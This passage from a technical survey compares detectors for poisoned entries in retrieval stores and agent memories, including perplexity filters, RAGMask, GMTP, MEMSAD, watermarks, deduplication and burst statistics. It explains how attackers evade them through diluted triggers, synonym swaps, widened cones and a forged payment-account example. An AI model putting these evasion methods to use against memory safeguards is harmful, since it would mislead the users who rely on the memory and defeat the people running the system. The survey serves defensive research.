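The gate's main weakness is that it also flagged 86% of natural hubs. A document that answers many questions is retrieved as often as a planted one, so someone has to check where it came from. Pathak (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Redundancy*, measured how enforcing the gate automatically as documents and queries arrived affected retrieval. In a medical collection, a standard measure of ranking quality fell by 27% when the gate only screened new documents and by 45% when it only removed stored ones that later exceeded the threshold. Quality also fell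 when no attacker was present. The test was severe because it used samples of 3,000 documents, repeated the same 50 queries, and rejected any document that appeared for six of them.

The count is only as good as its sample of queries. When a company takes up a new subject, it needs several sentinels on that subject, because the gate won't act on a hub confined to that subject until the hub reaches several sentinels. Li and colleagues found a related problem in a detector that used stored documents as its test queries. The detector reduced the Black-Hole attack's share of places from 77% to 7% when the attacker had built the vectors from stored documents. When the attacker had used public questions instead, the share fell only from 93% to 92%, because few of the test documents were close to the planted vectors.

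### Trigger, flood and hub compared

| Attack | Planted entries | Queries affected | What a defender can notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One to about 20 in the main experiments | Queries on any subject that contain the trigger | Perhaps odd words in the entry; few appearances until someone uses the trigger |
| Flood | About $k$ for each target question | One question and close variants of it | Several entries that appear together, each of which looks ordinary alone |
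| Hub | One in image search; often many in text stores | Many unrelated queries | A high count on any representative sample of queries |

A hub is the easiest of the three to detect by counting, because each appearance in retrieval results that helps the attacker also raises the hub's score.

The topic attack on HNSW falls between a flood and a hub. Its documents appeared for thousands of test questions, all on one topic. A company promoting a product may not need to reach more than one topic, and someone trying to redirect Norland's payments needs to reach only one question. Chen and colleagues applied two hub detectors, one counting appearances among nearest neighbours and the other counting incoming links in the graph, and neither flagged any of the planted documents.

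## Detecting entries that carry triggers

Counting how often the search returns an entry does little to detect triggers, because a triggered entry rarely comes up until somebody uses the trigger. A defender has to look for other signs, such as improbable wording, a trigger that doesn't survive rewording, or similarity to a triggered query that depends on only a few tokens. A detector called MEMSAD ignores wording and compares each new entry with the questions users have asked before.

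### Improbable wording

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, these probabilities combine into the perplexity

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 75 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from 75 equally likely ones. A perplexity filter discards every entry whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

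Because perplexity is averaged over all the tokens in an entry, a short trigger can go undetected among enough ordinary words. Suppose each ordinary token has a probability of 1 in 30, and each of three trigger tokens has a probability of 1 in 50,000. A 20-token entry containing the trigger then has a perplexity of about 91, and a 40-token entry containing it has a perplexity of about 52. A filter that rejects entries with a perplexity above 75 stops the short entry but admits the long one.

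Wang and colleagues tested such a filter at four thresholds, using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to score each entry before storage. The table gives attack success rates, and its last column comes from the MemPoison runs. "Plain trigger" again means MemPoison's trigger without the connecting sentence.

| Highest perplexity allowed | AgentPoison | Plain trigger | MemPoison | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
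|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0% | 0% | 40% | 71% |
| 100 | 0% | 19% | 66% | 78% |
| 150 | 17% | 55% | 87% | 85% |
| 200 | 39% | 59% | 88% | 86% |

The strictest filter stops AgentPoison and more than halves MemPoison's success rate. It also discards so many legitimate entries that the agent answers 71% of ordinary questions correctly, down from 86% with the loosest filter. A workplace memory is full of names, invoice numbers and clipped notes, which are also improbable text. The filter that stopped Tian and colleagues' attack had the same drawback.

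Wang and colleagues don't state which memory system they used for this test. It probably stored text verbatim, because AgentPoison's 39% at the loosest threshold is higher than any of its results in the three systems that rewrite entries.

In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, perplexity filtering did not help against AgentPoison. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the attack succeeded for 99% of triggered queries without a filter and 100% with one. BadRAG's success rate was 35% in both cases. The choice of threshold may explain much of the disagreement with Wang and colleagues, whose figure for AgentPoison rises from 0 to 39% as the threshold increases from 100 to 200.

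The benchmark also included a norm filter, which discards texts whose embedding vectors are unusually long. It left AgentPoison at 100% and BadRAG at 36%. This is unsurprising because the benchmark ranked texts by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length.

A perplexity filter that works well against cruder attacks can still miss planted text designed to be fluent. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, tested such a filter on three question-answering datasets. It removed all of Phantom's planted texts, which contain unnatural strings of tokens, but only 21 to 62% of those from AdvDecoding, an attack that uses a language model to choose tokens that read naturally.

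### Rewording entries and queries

Another defence is to have a language model paraphrase text, which may destroy the exact tokens an attack relies on. This doesn't require deciding whether an entry is malicious. Memory systems such as Mem0 already do something similar when they extract facts.

Wang and colleagues paraphrased each entry before storage and each query before retrieval, and repeated the test with four paraphrasing models. AgentPoison's success rate was 0% with all of them, and the plain trigger's was at most 4%. The conversational attack of Dong and colleagues, which uses no trigger, still succeeded in 27 to 30% of cases, and MemPoison in 77 to 89%. Accuracy on ordinary questions in the MemPoison runs was 76 to 82%, compared with 84 to 96% in the main tests without a defence, so paraphrasing probably reduced accuracy.

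MemPoison's trigger survives paraphrasing because it resembles a name, and a good paraphrase has to keep names. If the assistant reworded "Norland Paper" as "a northern stationery firm", the clerk would no longer find the account number.

Zhang and colleagues paraphrased only the query, which reduced AgentPoison's success rate to 48%. Paraphrasing the stored entries as well should work better, since the trigger then has to survive twice. If it had an independent 48% chance of surviving each time, it would survive both in about 23% of cases. Wang and colleagues measured 0%, but with different triggers, memories and paraphrasing models.

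Paraphrasing didn't help against the other two trigger attacks in the benchmark. BadRAG's success rate was practically unchanged at 34%. Phantom, which had failed completely without a defence, succeeded for 30% of queries once the system reworded them, and accuracy fell from 99% to 69%. Rewording changes which entries a query retrieves, and some rewordings may have moved the queries closer to the planted texts.

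### Masking tokens to see what a match depends on

A third approach measures trigger sensitivity directly. If an entry matches a query only because of a few tokens, hiding those tokens should sharply reduce their similarity. The test needs a query to compare the entry with, so it runs at retrieval time.

Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, describe a defence that works this way. RAGMask first retrieves more entries than the system needs. It divides each entry into segments of a fixed number of tokens, masks one segment at a time and computes the similarity to the query again. Let $v$ be the entry's original similarity and $v_j$ its similarity with segment $j$ masked. RAGMask keeps the segment if

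$$v_j + \delta > v,$$

where $\delta$ is the largest drop it tolerates, and removes the segment otherwise. It then ranks the cleaned entries again and passes the best ones to the language model.

In the earlier example, a forged entry had a similarity of 0.78 to a question with the trigger, and the entry bar for that question was 0.58. Suppose that masking the trigger in the entry lowers the similarity to 0.42. The drop of 0.36 is far above $\delta = 0.1$, so RAGMask removes the trigger, and the entry falls out of the results. Checking ten entries of 40 tokens in segments of five takes 80 extra embeddings per query. The added computation is manageable because embedding models are much smaller than the models that write answers.

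An attacker can respond by spreading the influence over several segments. If six segments each contributed 0.06 of the same 0.36, every segment would pass. This looks feasible, because Chang and colleagues' scattered fragments still worked on half of the embedding models they tried. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested their defences against four attacks, including a spread-out one, and report that the defences consistently reduced attack success across four embedding models. However, all four attacks made a document match a particular query, so the results are only indirect evidence about triggers that work across subjects.

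Their other defence, RAGPart, splits a document into fragments, embeds each one separately and averages the embeddings in different combinations. The system searches with each combination and keeps the documents that appear most often, so a trigger in one fragment has less influence on the result. The method suits long documents better than agent memories, where an entry is often a single sentence.

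GMTP, the method of Kim and colleagues, combines a test of influence with a test of wording. For each retrieved document $d$, it calculates how strongly the similarity to the query $q$ reacts to a small change in each token's vector $e_t$:

$$g_t = \left\lVert \nabla_{e_t} \, \text{sim}(q, d) \right\rVert.$$

GMTP selects up to ten tokens with the highest values. It masks each one in turn and uses BERT, a small language model trained to fill in missing words, to estimate the probability of the original token. The document's score is the average of the five lowest probabilities. GMTP discards the document if this score is below a tenth of the average for relevant documents in the same collection. Unlike perplexity, the score doesn't average over the whole text, so an attacker can't hide a few strange tokens among many ordinary ones.

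The researchers tested GMTP against PoisonedRAG, Phantom and AdvDecoding. For Phantom and AdvDecoding, they appended the trigger word "iPhone" to the queries. With DPR, a widely used embedding model, GMTP removed at least 99.9% of the planted documents for each of the three attacks, including AdvDecoding's fluent documents, many of which the perplexity filter had missed. The two trigger attacks then succeeded in at most 0.5% of cases.

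The filter also removed useful documents. In the tests of the two trigger attacks, a standard measure of ranking quality fell by 7% on Natural Questions, 13% on HotpotQA and 33% on MS MARCO when no attack was under way. Answer accuracy fell less. In the Phantom tests, it fell from 52.0% to 51.0% on Natural Questions and from 40.5% to 34.5% on MS MARCO without an attack.

### Rare names under a masking test

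Such tests can also push legitimate entries out of the results, as the code name Larkfield from the earlier example shows. Someone asks who approves payments for Larkfield, and the search returns the three genuine entries about the merger. RAGMask masks the name in each entry, finds that the similarity drops sharply and removes the name. General payment rules then replace these entries in the results, even though the user typed the name to find them. The procedure does not distinguish this drop from one caused by an attacker's trigger.

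GMTP is also likely to make this mistake. BERT can't predict an internal code name or the digits of an account number from context. Suppose relevant documents in the company's store score 0.30 on average, which puts the threshold at 0.03. A short note with the code name, an invoice number and a sum of money could easily score 0.02, and GMTP would discard it.

GMTP sets its threshold using documents from the same collection, so a store full of names and numbers would get a lower threshold. More genuine notes would then pass, along with more triggers that look like names. MemPoison appeared after GMTP, and how well GMTP would detect it is an open question.

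A trigger doesn't have to be rare. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) formally defines trigger tokens as frequent words associated with the attacker's topic. The word "iPhone" fits that definition. GMTP caught the attacks that used "iPhone" as a trigger because the planted documents also contained stranger tokens, which the attacker had added to match queries with that word. An attacker who can match those queries with normal prose leaves no such tokens to detect.

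### MEMSAD: comparing new entries with past questions

Gowda's write-time detector, MEMSAD, looks for entries that are unusually similar to users' questions. It keeps a history $H$ of recent queries and gives each new entry $c$ the score

$$s(c) = \frac{1}{2} \max_{q \in H} \cos(c, q) + \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{q \in H} \cos(c, q),$$

which is the average of the entry's highest and mean similarity to those queries. To find out what is normal, MEMSAD scores a sample of trusted entries, 50 in the main experiments, and computes their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. It rejects a new entry if

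$$s(c) > \mu + \kappa\sigma.$$

Gowda mostly uses $\kappa = 2$. A higher value lets more entries through, both genuine and planted.

Suppose the workplace assistant's history contains four questions, and its trusted entries have a mean score of 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.08. The threshold is then 0.40 + 2 × 0.08 = 0.56. The middle columns of this invented example show each new entry's similarity to the four questions:

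| New entry | Norland's account | Travel expenses | Holiday requests | Guest wifi | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged note with a false account number | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.25 | **0.68** |
| Genuine note confirming the account | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.24 | **0.61** |
| Norland's delivery schedule | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Forged entry that relies on a trigger | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

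For the forged note, the highest similarity is 0.90 and the mean is 0.47, which gives 0.68. MEMSAD rejects the note, but it also rejects the finance team's genuine one, because a good answer to a common question resembles that question too. The triggered entry passes easily because nobody has used the trigger yet, so the entry isn't close to any question in the history.

### Seeing the trigger in advance

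Gowda's measurements follow the same pattern. In a store of 1,000 entries with ordinary queries in the history, MEMSAD caught none of AgentPoison's planted entries. It caught 4 of 10 entries from the conversational attack of Dong and colleagues and 3 of 15 from a template-based version of InjecMEM. Lowering $\kappa$ to 1 didn't help against AgentPoison. When the history contained queries with AgentPoison's trigger, MEMSAD caught all of AgentPoison's entries with each of six embedding models.

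Suppose a fifth query in the example contains the trigger and has a similarity of 0.78 to the forged entry. The entry's score rises from 0.38 to 0.59, above the threshold of 0.56. The threshold would probably fall, because ordinary entries have little in common with triggered queries. In Gowda's store of 200 entries, the threshold fell from 0.473 to 0.436.

This kind of calibration assumes the defender has already seen the trigger. In a real attack, the entry arrives before the triggered query, so the history contains no such query when MEMSAD checks the entry. A defender who knew the trigger could find the entry with a simple text search. After a first attack, MEMSAD could still help detect later entries built around the same trigger, especially if the trigger is spelled differently.

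MemPoison should be even harder for MEMSAD to catch, though Gowda didn't test it. MemPoison's search pushes triggered texts away from ordinary ones, which would tend to make them less similar to ordinary queries too. A defender who looked for isolated entries instead would also flag many ordinary memories, because they are so varied that many of them look isolated. Gowda tried a standard outlier test, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an entry lies from the bulk of the others. It caught every planted entry but also flagged 96% of the legitimate ones.

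The history also determines how many legitimate entries MEMSAD rejects. In the main test it rejected none. In a separate test that varied the calibration queries, it rejected 9 to 14% of legitimate entries when the queries matched the agent's real work, 37% when half of them did, and over 95% when they were random or came from another field. Entries have little similarity to unrelated queries, so calibrating on them sets the threshold too low. The paper doesn't explain why, with well-matched queries, MEMSAD rejected no legitimate entries in one test and up to 14% in the other.

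A stricter threshold can stop an attack from spreading, but it can also reject legitimate entries. Gowda simulated 20 agents sharing a memory that contained five planted entries from the conversational attack. The agents sometimes stored what they had retrieved. With $\kappa = 2$, 90% of the agents had encountered a planted entry after 14 steps, the same as without a detector. With $\kappa = 1$, the attack didn't spread, but in another test that setting rejected 10% of legitimate entries.

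### What the gradient-coupling theorem guarantees

The paper's main theoretical result concerns an attacker who knows how MEMSAD works and tries to avoid it. It uses a simpler score that consists only of the highest similarity to a past query. Write $R$ for that similarity and let the detector's score be $D = g(R)$, where $g$ always increases. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla D = g'(R) \, \nabla R.$$

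The two gradients point in the same direction. Any small, continuous change an attacker makes to the entry's embedding to lower the detector's score therefore also lowers the entry's similarity to the query it resembles most, which is the similarity that gets it retrieved.

The argument is correct, but it only covers the closest query in the history. A triggered query isn't in the history, so an entry can move away from every past query and stay just as close to the triggered one. The paper also offers a guarantee that MEMSAD will detect any entry that is sufficiently closer to the target query than all trusted entries are, but the proof likewise assumes that the target query is in the history.

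An attacker can sometimes lower a planted entry's similarity enough to pass the detector and still have it retrieved. Suppose an entry needs a similarity of at least 0.68 to be retrieved for a past question, and the detector rejects entries whose highest similarity is above 0.75. A planted entry lowered from 0.90 to 0.72 would pass the detector and still be among the top results. Lowering the detector's threshold to 0.68 would close this gap, but the detector would then reject every new entry similar enough to be retrieved for that question, including genuine ones.

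The theorem also doesn't cover the score MEMSAD uses, which includes the mean similarity. Gowda argues that, under a further assumption, any small change that lowers this score must also lower the highest similarity. But the proof shows only that the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so a small change could still lower the score without lowering the highest similarity. If the forged note in the table kept its similarity of 0.90 to the Norland question but fell to 0.20 for the other three, its score would drop from 0.68 to 0.64 with no loss of retrieval. The note would still be flagged, but a similar drop could let an entry closer to the threshold pass.

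### The synonym loophole

An attacker edits an entry by changing words, so its embedding moves in discrete steps, which Gowda describes as a loophole. If replacing a word with a synonym moves the embedding by at most $\epsilon$, then $r$ replacements change both the similarity to a query and the detector's score by at most $r\epsilon$. The attacker can try many combinations and keep one that lowers the score slightly without affecting the entry's rank.

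In the experiment, a program replaced about four or five words per entry, choosing from more than 60 synonym pairs. Gowda reports that MEMSAD then missed all of the entries from AgentPoison and InjecMEM and 80% of those from the conversational attack, and that retrieval did not decline. The replacements changed the similarities by only 0.01 to 0.02.

By the paper's own bound, such small changes also have little effect on the detector's score, so they can bring an entry below the threshold only if it was barely above it. An entry that scored 0.68 would still score at least 0.66, well above the threshold of 0.56.

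The table of evasion rates doesn't identify the queries used to calibrate MEMSAD. With calibration on ordinary queries, AgentPoison's evasion rate was already 100% before any words were replaced with synonyms. With calibration on triggered queries, another table in the same paper shows MEMSAD catching all of AgentPoison's entries before and after the replacements. That table also shows MEMSAD catching 80% of the conversational attack's entries after the replacements, which is hard to reconcile with an evasion rate of 80%. One figure caption describes entries that MEMSAD always detected until synonyms moved them below the threshold. For such small changes to have that effect, nearly all of the entries must have started within about 0.02 of the threshold.

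An attacker who knows the threshold can still use synonyms to get a borderline entry past it. But the reported rates are poor evidence that synonyms alone defeat the detector. The trigger's absence from the history is enough to explain the rates for AgentPoison.

Gowda's extended version, MEMSAD+, also compares an entry's short letter sequences with those of ordinary entries, since synonyms change spelling even when they preserve meaning. It caught 60% of InjecMEM entries, up from 20%, and 40% after synonym replacement, up from 0%. The results don't include a false-positive rate for this version, which matters because product codes and foreign names also have unusual letter sequences and could cause legitimate entries to be flagged.

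### Watermarks and the perfect score

The paper's abstract reports that a combination of defences caught every planted entry from all three attacks without rejecting a legitimate one. Much of that result comes from a watermark, which is a statistical pattern that the system adds to the text it writes. A secret rule marks a share $\gamma$ of all possible characters or tokens as "green", and the system prefers green ones when it writes an entry. If $g$ of an entry's $n$ characters are green, the detector computes

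$$z = \frac{g - \gamma n}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)n}}$$

and rejects the entry if $z$ is below 1.5. With $\gamma = 0.45$, an entry of 100 characters with 60 green ones has a $z$ of about 3.0 and passes. Text from elsewhere would have about 45 green characters and a $z$ near zero.

In simulation, the watermark alone caught all three attacks. The combination rejects an entry if the watermark, MEMSAD or a third test flags it. That third test measures an entry's mean similarity to 16 fixed questions about the agent's field. The main results, with ordinary queries in MEMSAD's history, show how much the watermark contributes:

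| Attack | Watermark | MEMSAD | Fixed questions | Most that the last two could catch together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Conversational attack | 100% | 40% | 7% | 47% |
| InjecMEM | 100% | 20% | 60% | 80% |

Without the watermark, the combination would miss at least 53% of the conversational attack's entries and 20% of InjecMEM's. An appendix instead attributes the perfect result against the conversational attack to MEMSAD, on the grounds that this attack bypasses the watermark. That contradicts the main results, where the watermark detects 100% of the attack's entries and MEMSAD detects 40%.

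The fixed questions caught AgentPoison without any knowledge of its trigger, probably by detecting how central the planted texts were. In Gowda's version of the attack, these texts lay near the centre of the targeted queries, so a quarter of ordinary queries retrieved one of them. Gowda also used such central texts to set the test's threshold. The test would be less likely to catch a triggered entry further from the agent's usual subjects.

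A watermark can prove that a text passed through the system's own writing process. This helps against someone who edits the database directly, but not when the assistant writes the planted entry itself. If the workplace assistant reads a forged letter from Norland and saves a summary, it watermarks the false account number too. Gowda acknowledges that watermarking fails silently in such cases. These cases include the conversational attack and InjecMEM, the two attacks against which the combination most needs the watermark.

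Gowda also used GPT-4o-mini to classify each entry as malicious or legitimate. It got all 20 planted and 50 legitimate entries right for each attack, taking about 1.2 seconds per entry, compared with roughly a millisecond for MEMSAD. The planted entries were easy to recognise because they contained explicit commands, such as an instruction to override safety checks. A note that gives a plausible but false account number for a Norland branch office contains no command, and a model given only the note cannot detect that the number is wrong.

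## Detecting floods when entries are written

Each forged note in a flood can pass for an ordinary note, so checking entries one at a time may find nothing wrong. A write-time detector has to compare entries with each other. Gao and colleagues point out that such a detector judges plausible records without knowing which of them a later search will return together.

Exact copies are easy to find, but detection gets harder as the attacker varies the wording. Pathak and Sharma argue that no test based on embeddings alone can detect floods whose entries are least alike without unacceptable drawbacks.

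### Three checks for duplicates

The simplest check computes a hash, a short fingerprint of each text that changes completely if a single character changes. If two entries have the same hash, the store keeps only one. *POISONCRAFT* (2025), which uses the standard hash function SHA-256, describes this as common practice when systems take in documents.

A check for near copies breaks each text into shingles, which are overlapping sequences of words or characters. It then computes the Jaccard index, the measure of overlap mentioned earlier, for the two sets of shingles:

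$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

To find paraphrases, a system can compare embeddings and treat two entries as duplicates if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the workplace memory already contains the forged sentence "Pay Norland Paper into account 4471 from the first of May". The sentence has eleven words, so it has nine three-word shingles. The table compares it with five new entries, using invented cosine similarities.

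| New entry | Same hash | Jaccard index | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same sentence again | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| The same sentence with "start" instead of "first" | No | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| "Payments for Norland should now go to its new bank account, number 4471" | No | 0 | 0.88 |
| "A transfer to Norland bounced because its old account has closed" | No | 0 | 0.67 |
| The original sentence with the correct account number, 2086 | No | 0.50 | 0.97 |

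The hash finds only the exact copy. Changing one word alters three of the nine shingles, which leaves six shared out of twelve distinct shingles. The Jaccard similarity is therefore 0.50, and a threshold of 0.80 misses the edit. In a long document, the same edit would barely lower the similarity. A cosine threshold of 0.80 also finds the paraphrase, but it misses the note about the bounced transfer, which supports the same fraud without repeating the claim.

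The finance team's correction, in the last row, is closer to the forgery on both similarity measures than the attacker's paraphrase is, so any threshold that catches the paraphrase also catches the correction. If the store keeps the older of two duplicates, a forged entry that arrives first can block the true one.

Similarity thresholds differ between systems. Khan and Lipizzi's check skipped entries at 0.70. *CPA-RAG* (2025) uses 0.80 but describes comparing only the planted texts with each other, which can't show how many legitimate entries the filter would remove.

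### Finding near copies in a large store

Comparing every pair of texts takes too long in a large collection. Andrei Broder published MinHash in 1997, and the search engine AltaVista used it to find duplicate web pages. The method replaces each text with a short list of numbers. To get each number, it applies a hash function to all the text's shingles and keeps the smallest result. The probability that two texts have the same smallest value equals their Jaccard index. *Near-Duplicate Text Alignment under Weighted Jaccard Similarity* (2025) explains that this is because every shingle in the two texts combined is equally likely to have the smallest value, and the texts' smallest values match exactly when that shingle occurs in both.

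*SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a collection of Somali web texts, repeats this with 64 hash functions. The share of matching values estimates the Jaccard index, with a standard error of about 0.06 when the true index is 0.5. To avoid comparing all the lists, the method divides each one into 16 groups of four values and examines only pairs of texts that agree on at least one whole group. For two texts with Jaccard index $s$, the probability of this is

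$$1 - (1 - s^4)^{16}.$$

The formula gives over 99.9% for an index of 0.80 and 64% for 0.50. The paper states 98.4% for 0.80, which doesn't follow from its formula. The program then calculates the exact index for the selected pairs and treats those at 0.80 or above as duplicates.

This procedure removed 10.6% of about 1.08 million documents. Ordinary collections can evidently contain many near copies, so finding some is weak evidence of an attack.

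*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method for cleaning training data, using seven-character shingles. It notes that paraphrases, translations and short questions inside long documents can have a low Jaccard index. MinHash can therefore miss a flood of paraphrases, however many hash functions it uses.

### What removing duplicates achieves

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) tested a SHA-256 filter against its own attack. The filter did not change the attack's success rate in any of the six tests, because no two planted texts were identical. GPT-4 had written part of each one separately.

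The same filter can work against careless attackers. In one version of *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025), an attack on collections of images with text, the planted entries for a question all used the same image. The filter reduced them to one entry, which greatly weakened the attack. It had no effect on another version, which used generated images with small alterations.

Some agent memories use a language model to decide what to do when a new entry resembles a stored one. *AIM* (2026) describes a system that chooses between creating a new memory, updating an old one and doing nothing. MilaMem, a prototype in *HEAMS* (2026), also reviews its stored memories, using cosine similarity to find similar ones and a model to resolve duplicates and contradictions. A model can detect the difference between accounts 4471 and 2086, which a similarity threshold ignores, but it may be unable to tell which number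 is correct. If it treats the forged number as an update, the attacker can replace the genuine entry without a flood.

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) measured how Mem0's handling of duplicates affected false beliefs in a memory shared by several agents. When the agents ran on Llama, Mem0 absorbed 86% of the admitted entries, mostly by merging false statements into false beliefs already in the store. The memory still held a false belief in 60% of the test configurations, compared with 63% for the benchmark's own store.

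Merging can still undo much of a flood's effect. If merging reduces the five forged notes about Norland to one, the two entries with the correct account return to the results and outnumber the forgery. The model may follow the remaining forged note anyway.

### Looking for bursts

Pathak and Sharma look for suspicious groups among new entries instead of merging similar ones. Their detectors run after the sentinel-query gate, which the cone attack passes because each planted entry is retrieved for only a few sentinel queries.

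The burst statistic measures how similar a new entry $d$ is to others that arrive with it. If $N_C(d)$ contains the $C$ most similar entries in the same batch, then

$$\text{sim}(d) = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{d' \in N_C(d)} \cos(d, d').$$

Pathak and Sharma set the threshold using batches of real documents on a single topic, because these are the legitimate uploads most likely to look like a flood. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the statistic caught every entry in a cone of width 0.10, where two planted entries have a similarity of about 0.99.

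The attacker can respond by widening the cone. At widths of roughly 0.4 to 0.7, the entries passed both the gate and the burst statistic and still filled the results for the target query.

Even in a wide cone, the entries all serve the same question. Pathak and Sharma therefore added a co-retrieval statistic, which counts how often an entry and others in its batch would appear for the same sentinel. Let $M_{d,j}$ be 1 if entry $d$ would enter the results for sentinel $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $A_j$ be the number of entries in the batch that would enter them. Then

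$$\text{cor}(d) = \sum_j M_{d,j}\,(A_j - M_{d,j}).$$

Suppose five forged notes would all appear for the same two sentinel questions about Norland. Each note shares two sentinels with each of the four others, so it scores 2 × 4 = 8. If the five notes would each appear for different sentinels, they would score 0.

One run with both statistics and a stricter burst threshold gave these results for ten planted entries. The similarities between entries come from the cone formula.

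| Width | Similarity between two entries | Pass the burst statistic | Pass the co-retrieval statistic | Places taken undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05–0.40 | 0.86 or more | 0% | – | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.77 | 100% | 42% | 4.1 |
| 0.70 | 0.67 | 100% | 47% | 4.6 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 100% | 63% | 3.1 |

The attacker does best at a cone width of about 0.70. A wider cone gets more entries past the co-retrieval statistic, but a third of them are no longer similar enough to the query to reach the top ten. At the best width, the attacker kept an average of 4.5 of the top ten places over five runs.

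Accepting more false positives didn't help the defender. The attacker kept 4.5 places at every false-positive rate up to 10%, and lost them only when the co-retrieval threshold fell to zero, which also flagged every legitimate topic upload. Cutting the number of sentinels from 5,570 to 1,114 raised the attacker's share of the places from 44% to 88%.

A perplexity filter adds little because the attack also works with fluent text, and the filter flagged none of it. The fluent text had a median perplexity of 33, compared with 41 for ordinary documents. The filter did flag all the planted texts that a search program had assembled from unnatural token strings.

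It is unclear how much harm an attacker could do with 4.5 of the ten places. The model repeated the planted claim for 88% of queries in a test where the attacker held all ten and only had to pass the gate. With both statistics in use, genuine entries would keep about half the places. An operator who saw half of a batch trigger an alarm would also probably inspect the rest.

### A limit on tests that see only embeddings

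Pathak and Sharma argue that the problem isn't specific to their two statistics. They consider every detector that sees only the embeddings of a batch of new entries and a fixed set of sentinel queries. Let $\mathcal{A}_\delta$ be the distribution of batches that the attack produces at width $\delta$, and $\mathcal{B}$ the distribution of legitimate batches of the same size on one topic. Every such detector satisfies

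$$\text{recall} - \text{false-positive rate} \le \text{TV}(\mathcal{A}_\delta, \mathcal{B}).$$

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

The proof treats "the detector flags this batch" as an event, since the detector's decision depends only on its input. The probability of this event is the recall when the batch is an attack and the false-positive rate when the batch is legitimate. These two rates can't differ by more than the largest difference, over all events, between an event's probability under attack and its probability under legitimate use. If the detector also makes random choices, its rates are averages over several such events, so the same limit applies.

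Suppose a detector can distinguish only loose, medium and tight batches. Attack batches are loose in 10% of cases, medium in 30% and tight in 60%, while legitimate uploads are loose in 20%, medium in 40% and tight in 40%. The total variation distance between these two distributions is 0.20, so no rule can have a recall more than 20 percentage points above its false-positive rate. Flagging all tight batches reaches this limit, with a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 40%.

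The inequality holds for any two distributions, so it gives a specific limit on flood detection only when the distance is known. If the attacker can choose a width at which the distance is only 0.03, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% can catch at most 4% of attacks. Pathak and Sharma argue that the distance is close to zero because a wide cone and a legitimate upload on a niche subject both form a group of related entries in a region that few sentinels cover. They support this with experiments and geometry but don't prove it.

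The 4.5 remaining places, which they also cite as evidence of a distance near zero, are evidence against it. At the two widths that worked best for the attacker, the co-retrieval statistic alone flagged more than half of the planted entries, with a threshold set to flag 1% of legitimate ones. Whole batches would have a higher false-positive rate, since one wrongly flagged entry is enough to flag a batch, but a large difference between planted and legitimate batches would remain. The attacks were therefore quite distinguishable from the uploads used to set the threshold.

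The proposition also applies only to filters that rely on the embeddings and sentinels, which is narrower than the abstract's claim that the attack defeats "every ingestion-time filter". Other write-time checks use information that the embeddings and sentinels don't provide. For example, a language model could read ten new notes and find the same unfamiliar account number in all of them, or a filter could check who wrote them.

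### The classifier test

The strongest evidence for the limit comes from a classifier that Pathak and Sharma trained on thousands of attack and legitimate batches. They gave it every signal they could compute from embeddings and sentinels, including the similarities within a batch, the shape of the group, both statistics and the distance to the sentinels.

The classifier's AUC is the probability that it gives a random attack a higher score than a random legitimate batch. Guessing gives 0.5. The classifier scored a perfect 1.00 against batches of real documents in their natural positions, including batches on unusually tight topics and on niche topics that few sentinels covered.

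Pathak and Sharma considered this comparison unfair because the classifier was only recognising the attack's location. They created legitimate uploads in the same kind of location by taking tight groups of real documents and moving their embeddings to thinly covered directions that the gate admits. The classifier's AUC against these uploads was 0.46, no better than guessing. At a false-positive rate of 1% on a stream of legitimate batches that included such uploads, it caught 4.2% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of the relocated uploads.

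The result depends heavily on those relocated uploads, which nobody wrote. If real uploads rarely land in such locations, location helps identify attacks. For example, if only one legitimate batch in 200 landed there, a filter could quarantine every batch in those locations and catch nearly all the attacks, with a false-positive rate of about 0.5%. The total variation distance would then be close to 1, and the proposition would allow almost perfect detection.

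This would burden only people who write about subjects the memory hardly covers yet, and their entries may be the most useful new ones. In the workplace memory, legitimate batches could also appear at the attacker's location. If Norland really changed banks, the finance team might store a letter, a reminder and a note about a failed payment on the same day, and these entries would closely resemble the flood. How often this happens varies between memories, so a test on public document collections can't measure it.

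The classifier's failure also doesn't prove that every other test would fail, since a better classifier or a different set of features might succeed. A successful classifier would show that the total variation distance is large, because any detector's recall minus its false-positive rate is a lower bound on that distance.

### Other embedding models and divided stores

Pathak and Sharma repeated the attack against the combined statistics with five embedding models. Anisotropy, measured as the average similarity between queries, ranged from 0.06 for MiniLM to 0.74 for E5-large. The attacker kept between 7.6 and 9.3 of the ten places on every model, so the weakness doesn't depend on how crowded the embeddings are. The attacker kept the most places with E5-large, even though the gate was strictest with that model and admitted only 9% of single documents placed on a target query.

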